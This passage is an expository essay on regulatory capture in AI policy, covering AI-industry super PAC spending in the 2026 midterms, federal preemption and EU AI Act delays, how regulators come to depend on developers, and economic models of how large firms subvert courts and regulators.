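Rich countries look far better than poor ones on conventional measures of corruption, but the gap is smaller on this index. The Nordic countries score well on both, while the United States and Chile rank substantially worse for capture than for corruption. Kaufmann's explanation is that where bribery is risky, powerful private actors may prefer to change the law to make what they want legal. The American score has worsened a good deal since 1996, most sharply after 2017, though it had recovered somewhat by 2022.

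Kaufmann advises reading the index cautiously and treats differences of less than about 5 to 8 points on its 100-point scale as immaterial. Because inequality makes up about a sixth of the index, a country where the rich get richer will score as more captured even if they do not influence the legislature. The index is therefore unsuitable for showing that wealth causes capture. It also has no direct measure of lobbying, so its evidence on lawful influence is mostly indirect.

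### AI money in the 2026 midterms

American campaign finance shows lawful influence more directly, because committees must report much of their spending. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI companies and their investors funded two rival networks of super PACs in the 2026 congressional elections.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief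 executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Both groups drew on donors with a financial interest in how AI is regulated.

The most quoted total, $250 million, comes from White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, and most of it is cryptocurrency money. The main figures count different things:

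| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together, whole election cycle | White |
| $170 million | The crypto part of that total | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | The two main AI networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future alone, general election, mostly safe seats | Stan |
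| 5% | Share of AI super PACs' direct spending that went to contested general election races, as of late October | Sledge |

Some political money is hard to trace even with public filings. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The network did not respond to a request for comment.

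The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. State legislator Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

The industry's $8.1 million may have caused Bores's defeat, but a single race can't establish that, and his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. Even if the money did decide the race, the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

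In the general election, the side with crypto or AI backing lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending in the Ohio Senate race. The AI money that White lists in the nine defeats comes to only about $7 million.

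Leading the Future spent more than half of that backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. White puts the spending at nearly $4.1 million and Stan at $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Public First spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who lost in November. In Colorado, it opposed a Republican incumbent who lost his seat.

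### Overriding the states and delaying Europe's rules

Leading the Future's main legislative goal is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

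Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that fifty sets of state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and that AI models are used across state borders. Opponents mainly worry that Congress might remove the state rules and put little in their place. A federal law could also set a minimum and let states go further, but companies would then still face some of the same complexity.

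Federal preemption is attractive to a lobby whatever its merits. A company that has lost in ten state capitals can undo all ten defeats with one victory in Congress. Capturing many legislatures is more expensive than capturing one, so preemption removes a protection against capture. But a company that wanted strict rules might also prefer to fight only once, so we can't tell from support for a national rulebook alone whether someone wants strict or weak rules.

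In Europe the argument has been about when AI rules should take effect. The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and the first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

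The companies got much of what they asked for, but this does not prove that they caused it. The technical standards that firms were supposed to follow were late, so lawmakers might have postponed the duties even without the letter. Delay still helps a company, because it can keep selling a system and build up customers who will later object to losing it.

### Did the money fail?

One reading of the midterms is that political spending fails when voters care about the issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links Democratic victories with opposition to AI data centres, and Stan reports that voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

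If this reading is right, political spending should succeed more often in contests that fewer people follow, and the crypto results fit that prediction. Of the $48.5 million that crypto committees spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners. Their main network, Fairshake, lost three out of four competitive general election races.

The AI results are a poor test, though. Democrats won control of Congress, and much of the AI money in close races had gone to Republicans, who might have lost anyway. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those whose backers wanted stricter rules, so voters do not seem to have been punishing deregulation in particular. The industry had also largely stayed out of contested races. Sledge's sources think it did so because it had realised how unpopular it was. If they are right, public opinion had influenced where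 the industry spent its money before anyone voted.

On another reading, the money works mainly by deterring legislators from introducing bills. Sledge describes Leading the Future as following a model Fairshake developed in 2024, when it built a very large fund and used it to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. That year Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto company Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". A legislator who believes this may drop a bill even if no one spends money against her.

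The pattern of spending fits this reading better. Donations to candidates in safe seats are unlikely to change who wins, but they can put the donor on friendly terms with people who are certain to be in office. Gould did much the same in the 1860s. Backing such candidates also improves a committee's record. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Fairshake's spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92%.

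It is hard to tell whether the threat works, because bills go unwritten for many reasons and nobody keeps a record of unwritten bills. A fair test would compare legislators of the same party in similar districts, some facing a plausible industry-funded challenge and some not, and count the AI bills they sponsored before and after June 2026. If Bores's defeat frightened legislators, those facing a challenge should have sponsored fewer bills afterward, relative to the others. Bores thinks the spending drew attention to AI as an issue. White argues that Sherrod Brown's victory in Ohio, despite the $64 million spent against him, has given lawmakers much less reason to be afraid.

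Both readings may be partly true. Voters can defeat a candidate or block a data centre, but they rarely follow the definitions and deadlines in a technical bill, where companies have the most to gain. The money spent in safe seats is probably meant more to scare legislators than to choose winners, though there is little evidence so far that it has stopped AI legislation.

Very capable AI could make this quieter work much cheaper. A system that can read every bill in fifty legislatures, draft amendments and prepare a different argument for each committee member would do what now takes a large lobbying staff. Consumer groups could do the same if they had access to equally good systems, but under capability concentration the developer would be lobbying with a system that its opponents could not buy.

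### Courts as a check on captured laws

Voters are unlikely to repeal a provision they have never heard of, so some American legal scholars would give state courts a larger role. Courts normally uphold an economic law if they can think of any rational reason for it. Under the scholars' proposal, called anticapture review, a court would first look for warning signs, such as a benefit to a very narrow group at the expense of people with no organised voice. If it found them, the state would have to prove that the law served the public.

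State constitutions offer some support for this, because many of them contain nineteenth-century bans on special laws for particular companies. State courts have also sometimes reviewed economic rules more closely. In 2015 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a requirement that people who remove eyebrow hair with thread complete 750 hours of training, much of it irrelevant to their work. But the court based its decision on how heavy the burden was, so it did not have to decide whether the requirement was a result of capture.

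Einer Elhauge argued in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* (1991) that a judge cannot call a group's influence excessive without a prior view of how much influence the group should have. He added that groups with an advantage in the legislature may well have one in court too. In the early twentieth century, American courts struck down limits on working hours as favours to particular groups, and many lawyers now regard those rulings as judges imposing their own economic views.

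The same problem would soon arise in AI law. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Anthropic says it supports regulation because of the risks. A judge reviewing a testing law that Anthropic had backed would have to decide who was right about the company's motives, or find a way to rule without considering them. Northgate could argue that the same law favors better-prepared rivals, and it could afford years of litigation. Even if judges decided every such case correctly, they could do nothing about bills that legislators were too frightened to introduce.

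## How regulators come to depend on those they oversee

Even a strict law usually needs an agency to apply it. Some economists think regulators are harder to subvert than courts, but an agency also gives a company a single office to win over. Northgate could lose in the legislature and still do well if the officials who test its models depend on its data, engineers and goodwill.

### Why an industry might want to be regulated

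In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argues that industries acquire regulation because the state can lawfully coerce people, which even the richest company cannot do. An industry can use the state's power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices.

Stigler thought most industries would rather be protected from rivals than receive cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, if it could have kept the money to itself. But new refiners would have claimed a share of any subsidy, so the existing ones preferred the quota. By the same logic, an established AI developer should prefer a licence that newcomers can't get over a grant it would have to share with them.

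His main statistical evidence was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. Trucks threatened railways less in states where rail hauls were long, and those states did allow heavier trucks. For four-wheel trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul, after controlling for road quality and the number of trucks on farms. Texas and Louisiana restricted competition more directly, allowing 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railway station but only 7,000 for a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railway.

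A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results. Stigler acknowledged that only nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant.

He wrote that criticising a railway regulator for favouring railways was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He concluded that reformers would achieve nothing by preaching to the commissioners unless someone also changed the political support the commissioners relied on.

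Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later offered a less absolute version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his point that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms, because they can more easily afford to comply. If testing a model costs $5 million, Northgate can easily pay, but a start-up may have to close. This would be true even if Northgate had opposed the rule.

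### What it takes to show capture

Stigler believed that researchers should infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so anyone looking for winners is bound to find them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore propose a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should:

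1. say what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be mistaken;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry intended this, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The first step is the most awkward because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter has suggested on ProMarket that the aims of the statute the agency is supposed to carry out could serve as the standard. That is practical, but it assumes the statute serves the public. If Northgate had written its own exemption into the law, an agency that faithfully applied the exemption would pass this test.

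Proving intent is also difficult. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which let in no new major airline between its creation in 1938 and 1971, does not quite meet their standard, because it is still hard to prove that the airlines caused its policies.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the rules or start again. Stigler was mainly worried about rules that keep out competitors, but Carpenter and Moss think that in recent decades the more plausible danger has been "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. In the 1990s and early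 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

### The railway commission

The classic American case is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to oversee the railways. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to have it abolished. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision but did very little of it, and that as it aged it would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things".

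Scholars have quoted this letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. But Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction, from a lawyer with an interest in the outcome. It doesn't show whether the commissioners went on to act as the lawyer hoped.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that the railways were the most important advocates of federal railway regulation. Harbeson (1967), a review article on Kolko's book *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, contrasts this with the usual view that farmers and other shippers forced regulation on unwilling railways. In Kolko's account, the railways wanted stable rates and profits, which they had failed to achieve by agreement among themselves, and they found the states harsher and more difficult to influence. He conceded that the railways had not started the movement and that no law could have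 passed without support from shippers.

If Kolko was right, he had good evidence of the railways' intent and action, but it is less clear that policy moved away from the public interest, since stable rates may have suited many shippers too. *Regulation in America* (McCraw, 1975), a survey of the literature, cites two other historians who concluded that railway men had supported regulation only reluctantly.

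Albro Martin argued that after Congress strengthened the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1906, its decisions deprived the railways of capital and began their long decline. McCraw thinks Martin gave too little weight to competition from trucks, cars and airlines. Even so, the commission refused the railways large rate increases in the years after 1906, which is hard to explain if they controlled it.

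The evidence for capture is stronger after 1935, when Congress also put interstate trucking under the commission. New carriers needed a certificate, while existing firms could claim one under a "grandfather" clause. Stigler reported about 43,000 new applications between 1944 and 1959. Over the same period, the number of carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 to 16,000, although trucks were moving far more freight. Mergers may explain part of the fall. Stigler saw no respectable economic reason to restrict entry, so the public probably lost. But Congress had told the commission to require certificates, so if capture is judged against the aims of the statute, any capture took place mostly in Congress.

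So the commission passes different parts of the test in different decades, and perhaps never all three at once. By 1952, the political scientist Samuel Huntington thought it had come to rely on the railways for political support. In *The ICC Re-Examined*, he defended his proposal to move the commission's regulatory work into the Department of Commerce, under the secretary's policy guidance. This would have made the regulator less dependent on the railways and more dependent on the president. The same change would be worse for AI regulation, because the president may also control some of the systems that need regulating.

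### What people close to AI policy reported

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid change, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

An early attempt to find out what was happening in practice came from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees saw a list of possible methods of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy:

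| Method | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for instance by framing regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition. It predicts that a regulator would face at least as much pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, as from those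 firms.

We can use the interviews to identify which methods to look for, but not to judge how well those methods worked. The sample was small and left out the companies' side, and the list may have prompted some answers. There was also very little AI regulation to capture at the time. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would have had trouble agreeing on the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test.

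A regulator can come to depend on a company for four main things: information, staff, tools and money, and a general outlook.

### What only the company knows

A developer that knows more than the regulator about an unreleased model can withhold awkward results or choose which favourable ones to share. For instance, Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A company can also draw officials into technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more of.

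Public comments on proposed rules are one of the few visible records of information passing from companies to regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should have cited more sources than other comments did.

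A public comment of typical length from a business cited about four sources, while one of the same length from a university cited nearly ten. Civil society groups and government bodies also cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but that share was not reliably different from the share in other groups. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control over what regulators know.

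Citations are an incomplete measure of what companies know and how much they influence rules. A company's main advantage is its unpublished information, which never appears as a citation. Companies also have lobbyists and private meetings, and may see no need to put their best evidence in a public file. A short list of sources does not mean little influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, so a mention in the final document does not prove influence either.

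The independent evaluator METR had much better access than any of these commenters. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, so having this access did not keep METR from criticizing the company.

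But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. This may well be a good reason, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could do harm. There was also evidence to redact only because Anthropic had allowed an outside assessment. Still, readers have to take METR's word for how strong the evidence is, and Anthropic, the company being assessed, decided what they could see. METR's access depended on permission, which a company can refuse next time. A regulator with legal powers could demand the full evidence and keep the dangerous parts confidential.

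### Staff who change sides

Movement between agencies and companies is the easiest source of dependence to trace, because people's jobs are usually on record. The best-known study, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, compared American patent examiners' decisions with their later careers. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms they might have joined. The patents they granted as a result tended to be of lower quality.

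Patent examiners make thousands of similar decisions, which makes such a comparison possible. An AI regulator might make five important decisions a year, each about a different model. Researchers could record who left for which company but would struggle to show that the prospect of a job had changed any decision. That prospect could even make officials stricter, since a company may want to hire the official who found the most faults in its product.

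Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much movement between government and industry already mattered. Two brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Others thought such movement was not yet a major problem but would grow once there were rules to interpret. One pointed out that few credible experts on AI policy both lacked ties to industry and would refuse to work for it after leaving government.

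### Tools and money

An agency may also need the products of a company it oversees. Suppose the agency that oversees Northgate uses Northgate's model to read incident reports, because rival models miss twice as many serious cases. Suspending Northgate's licence would then damage the agency's own work. Under capability concentration, the agency might have no adequate substitute.

Money can have a similar effect. Carpenter and Moss note that American banks could choose a legal form that put them under the least demanding regulator. Several of those regulators relied on fees from the banks they supervised, so a strict one risked losing income. Contracts, fees and budgets are easy to count, but it is harder to show that they changed an agency's decision.

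In November 2023, the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI. In 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both are publicly funded, so neither depends on developers for its basic budget. But they recruited skilled staff from the small number of people who had worked on advanced AI models. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind to be chief scientist of the British institute, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American one.

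The American and British AI safety institutes depended on developers mainly for access. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. When the British government set up its institute, it said the institute would not be a regulator. Neither institute began with legal power to demand a model, inspect a data centre or stop a release, so if their testers found a serious fault, they had to rely on the developer or another part of government to act on it. The institutes also had a reason to be tactful, because an offended developer might share less next time.

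The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

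Outside auditors could learn much more than officials who see only what a company publishes. But companies will have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first audits may start from each company's own idea of good controls. If a company also chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to go easy on it. An experiment in Gujarat found that pollution auditors reported more truthfully when factories no longer chose or paid them. The value of the audits will depend largely on whether anyone outside the company sees the full findings, and on what happens to a company that ignores them.

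### A shared outlook

Officials who spend years talking to an industry may come to see its problems as the industry does, even without bribes or job offers. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. In AI it seems to work largely through status. Wei and colleagues interviewed one person who described politicians wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another who described executives dismissing critics as people who had never built anything.

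This kind of dependence is the hardest to measure, because an official who agrees with a company may have absorbed its views or may have been convinced by the evidence. Carpenter and Moss would count a change in outlook as capture only if it harmed the public and firms had deliberately brought it about.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to control the narrative (such as claims that regulation stifles innovation) and violations or contentious interpretations of existing law.

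These counts measure how often journalists reported such behaviour around four prominent events, not how often it changed a policy. Some claims about innovation may also be true, and a company that makes a correct argument for selfish reasons has not captured the regulator. For the second step of the test, researchers would need to compare what officials believed or drafted before and after the contact, which usually requires internal documents.

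### Weak because captured, or just weak?

Defenders of close contact reply that regulators need the industry's expertise. Most people who understand the strongest models have worked for the companies that make them, and rules written without their help might be useless or harmful. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable.

Regulation can also be weak because the regulator lacks people, money or legal power. One of their interviewees gave the example of racially targeted housing adverts on Facebook. In this account, breaches of long-standing rules went on for years because enforcement officials didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply the rules online. This was a failure of detection, the second link in the chain, and it didn't require anyone to influence the regulator.

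The two explanations call for nearly opposite remedies. An agency that lacks capacity probably needs more engineers from industry and closer contact with the companies, but both could make things worse if the agency is captured. Cutting a captured agency's powers is also risky. *Fighting Power with Power* (Bagg, 2021) argues that a state with too little power also lets dominant groups extend their advantages.

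The pattern of an agency's mistakes can help distinguish capture from a lack of capacity. Suppose an agency reviews safety reports from many developers, and later incidents reveal which faults it missed. If it missed 40% of the faults at every company, it probably lacked capacity. If it missed 15% at small companies and 60% at Northgate, it may be captured, but Northgate's models may also be harder to test. Giving the agency more and better testers would help show which explanation is right. If the gap then closed, the models were probably harder to test. If the gap remained, and the agency's files showed that managers had met with Northgate and then dropped faults their testers had reported, capture would be much more likely.

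How the agency uses its powers would also help show whether it has been captured. An agency that keeps asking for inspectors and subpoena powers, and uses them when it gets them, does not look captured. Capture seems more likely if the agency can demand Northgate's logs but never does, though it may only be afraid of losing an expensive lawsuit.

The hardest case is an agency that is weak because the industry wanted it weak. Its staff could be honest, overworked and unsympathetic to Northgate, while Northgate's lobbyists worked each year to keep the agency's budget small. All the evidence inside the agency would point to a lack of capacity. Researchers would have to examine lobbying over the agency's budget and legal powers, as well as its rules, to find the capture.

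## How courts are bought, worn down or bypassed

A company that an agency fines can usually appeal to a judge, and where no agency exists, the people a company has harmed have only the courts. Anyone who failed to shape the rule or win over the regulator therefore gets another chance to escape in court. The crudest way is to bribe or frighten the judge. Outspending the other side, dragging the case out, settling it privately or moving it to a friendlier forum is legal and may be cheaper.

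### Why the weak stop suing

Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer (2003), in *The injustice of inequality*, model a civil case in which the plaintiff really was harmed. The judge gains V from ruling correctly, perhaps because he cares about the law or doesn't want a higher court to reverse him. Each side can secretly offer him a bribe. If he takes a bribe and rules against the side that paid it, that side can expose him. Exposure by the defendant would do him damage Z_D, and exposure by the plaintiff would do him damage Z_P.

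A bribe in this model matters mainly because it gives the briber a hold over the judge. Nobody offers more than the punishment he could inflict, because the judge would then keep the money and rule for the other side anyway. The plaintiff already has V in her favour and can add at most Z_P. The defendant wins if Z_D is greater than the two together, so the plaintiff wins only if

V > Z_D − Z_P.

Suppose the harm was worth 20 and bringing a case costs 3. V varies by judge and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The plaintiff doesn't know which judge she will get.

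| Who sues whom | Z_D | Z_P | Gap | Result if V = 3 | Chance of winning, judge unknown | Expected gain before the cost of suing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equals | 5 | 4 | 1 | Plaintiff wins | 90% | 17.2 |
| A weak plaintiff sues a giant | 10 | 1 | 9 | Defendant wins | 10% | 1.95 |
| A public prosecutor sues the same giant | 10 | 8 | 2 | Plaintiff wins | 80% | 12.8 |

The expected gains are a little lower than the chance of winning times 20, because even a plaintiff in the right sometimes has to match the other side's offer. It is more natural to think of the prosecutor's 8 as her power to appeal, investigate and embarrass, although taken literally it would mean that she bribes the judge too. Glaeser and colleagues consider only private suits, but Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) remark in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* that defendants are much less likely to subvert a court when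 a powerful regulator brings the case.

The weak plaintiff would spend 3 to gain 1.95, so she doesn't sue. The giant can predict this. If harming her earns it 10, it keeps the 10 and pays nothing, although she loses 20. If it expected an equal or a prosecutor to sue, it would expect to lose about 18 and would leave the victim alone. Harm therefore rises as power becomes more unequal, and it falls mostly on people who never appear in court. Few lawsuits in a country may mean that there is very little wrongdoing or that victims have given up on suing.

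Cheap AI lawyers would not solve this problem on their own. If they cut the cost of suing from 3 to 1, the weak plaintiff would sue, but she would still win only one time in ten. The giant would expect to lose about 7 in bribes and damages, less than the 10 it gains, so it would harm her anyway. Better access to court helps much more if the judge is also harder to influence.

The outcome also depends on the difference in power between the two sides rather than the ratio. If two nearly equal sides, with power of 5 and 4, both became ten times as powerful, the gap between them would grow from 1 to 10, which is enough to defeat every judge in the example. An arms race in legal AI could therefore make courts less reliable in large disputes even if both sides' power grew by the same factor.

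People who can't protect their wealth also invest less, so wealth becomes more concentrated among those who can protect theirs. The 2002 working-paper version of *The Injustice of Inequality* includes a rough test using 87 countries. Where the rule of law was weak, a 10-point rise on a 100-point measure of income inequality went with annual economic growth about 0.9 percentage points lower. Where the rule of law was strong, inequality was barely related to growth. Glaeser and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since slow growth could also cause inequality or weaken the courts.

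Their model assumes that victims know who harmed them. Victims often do when a business partner breaks a contract, but they may not when an AI system has quietly manipulated a market or leaked someone's records. If they don't know whom to sue, even an honest court will have no case to hear.

### Small fines and enormous damages

Glaeser and Shleifer's companion model is about whether a country should rely on courts or regulators to prevent accidents. A court usually orders a large payment after a rare accident. A regulator can impose a much smaller fine for a missing precaution, whether or not an accident has happened. A company that can escape a penalty by intimidation, delay or political pressure has more reason to do so when the penalty is large.

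Suppose a precaution costs Northgate $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $5 billion of harm, so the precaution prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year and is well worth having. An inspector would notice its absence half the time. The law could make Northgate take it in three ways:

| Regime | When Northgate pays | Chance of paying because it skipped the precaution | Smallest penalty that works |
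|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The inspector finds the precaution missing | 50% | $20 million |
| Negligence | An accident happens and the precaution was missing | 2% | $500 million |
| Strict liability | Any accident happens | 1% (the extra risk) | $1 billion |

Suppose that Northgate can escape any penalty by spending $100 million on subverting justice. A threat of $1 billion in damages then deters it no more than a threat of $100 million. Skipping the precaution saves Northgate $10 million and adds only $1 million to its expected costs under strict liability, or $2 million under negligence. But if the regulator's fine is $30 million, Northgate won't spend $100 million to avoid it. It expects to lose $15 million a year by skipping the precaution, so it takes the precaution.

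Which regime is best depends on what it costs to subvert justice:

- Above $1 billion, either form of liability works. Liability is then better than regulation, because a company that knows the precaution is useless in its own case can skip it. The regulator can't tell such companies apart and makes them all pay.
- Between $500 million and $1 billion, only negligence works among the two forms of liability. It gives the ideal result if the companies that don't need the precaution have few accidents.
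- Between $20 million and $500 million, only regulation reliably changes behaviour. In this example it is better than doing nothing if the precaution would help at more than one company in five.
- Below $20 million, neither courts nor regulators work, and Glaeser and Shleifer think the government should do nothing. Companies would ignore the rules anyway and waste money on subverting them.

They give a Russian example of the last case. Under pressure from Western donors, Russia set up an anti-monopoly commission in 1992. The commission could not stand up to the large enterprises, so it drew up lists of small firms, such as bakeries, that might abuse their local market power. Owners often had to pay bribes to get their firms off the lists.

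A company's growth can move a country from one case to the next. Suppose it costs Northgate $600 million to subvert justice. The smallest effective negligence penalty is $500 million, so the company would rather pay the penalty. If the company becomes ten times as large, and its precautions and accidents grow in proportion, that penalty rises to $5 billion. If subversion still costs $600 million, only regulation will work. Glaeser and Shleifer use this argument to explain why the United States turned to regulators as its companies grew. But if Northgate became a hundred times as large, even the regulator's fine would have to be $2 billion, and regulation would fail too.

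Glaeser and Shleifer also compare stock markets in the Czech Republic and Poland, two post-communist countries with similar incomes. In the 1990s the Czech Republic left securities fraud largely to the courts, while Poland adopted strict rules and an independent commission. The Czech market collapsed amid widespread fraud, while the Polish one grew quickly. The comparison fits the model, but it involves only two countries, which differed in other ways too.

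The main weakness of the case for regulation is that an agency stays in place, so a company that captures it can benefit for years. If Northgate spent $150 million to secure a friendly regulator for twenty years, that would be $7.5 million a year, less than the precaution costs. Regulation would then fail, even though subverting it cost far more than the fine. Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that companies can capture regulators, but argue that around 1900 people had better reason to worry about judges.

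### Gilded Age courts

Their evidence about those judges comes mainly from the decades after the American Civil War. Businessmen used the political machines that controlled nominations to influence who became a judge. William Tweed, who ran New York's machine, put Albert Cardozo on the state's Supreme Court, where Cardozo let off several hundred criminals who were or might be useful to him. The journalist Lincoln Steffens reported that during the trial of a corrupt mayor of Minneapolis, someone offered the jury foreman $28,000 to quit and hired a thug from Chicago to kill him. Henry Demarest Lloyd accused Standard Oil of bribing and intimidating witnesses and of stealing evidence. Both writers were campaigning against what they described, so the details are less certain than the general pattern.

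Accident compensation better shows what ordinary people got from the courts. By 1900, industrial accidents were killing about 35,000 Americans a year and injuring some two million. The economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor estimate that a dead worker's family received eight months' pay on average, and that about 40% of families received nothing. The family had to prove that the employer was negligent, and could still lose if the worker or a colleague had also been careless.

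A railway that admitted liability for one family's small claim would be open to every similar claim afterwards, so it had reason to spend far more on defeating the claim than the claim was worth. The family had no such reason, because it would never bring another case.

These figures show that the courts did little for victims, but not that anyone subverted the courts. A judge who sincerely believed that companies needed protection from lawsuits would have reached the same results. Glaeser and Shleifer say the exact mechanism doesn't matter for their purpose, but it does matter for choosing a remedy, because protecting judges from bribes will not change a legal rule they honestly accept.

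In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), a railway started a fire that spread to several houses. The court limited the railway's liability to the house next door, reasoning that the alternative was a liability "to meet which no private fortune could be adequate". Judges can hesitate to ruin a major company even when no one has bribed them. A court might also hesitate to ruin an AI developer that hospitals and banks relied on.

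### Russia's bankruptcy judges

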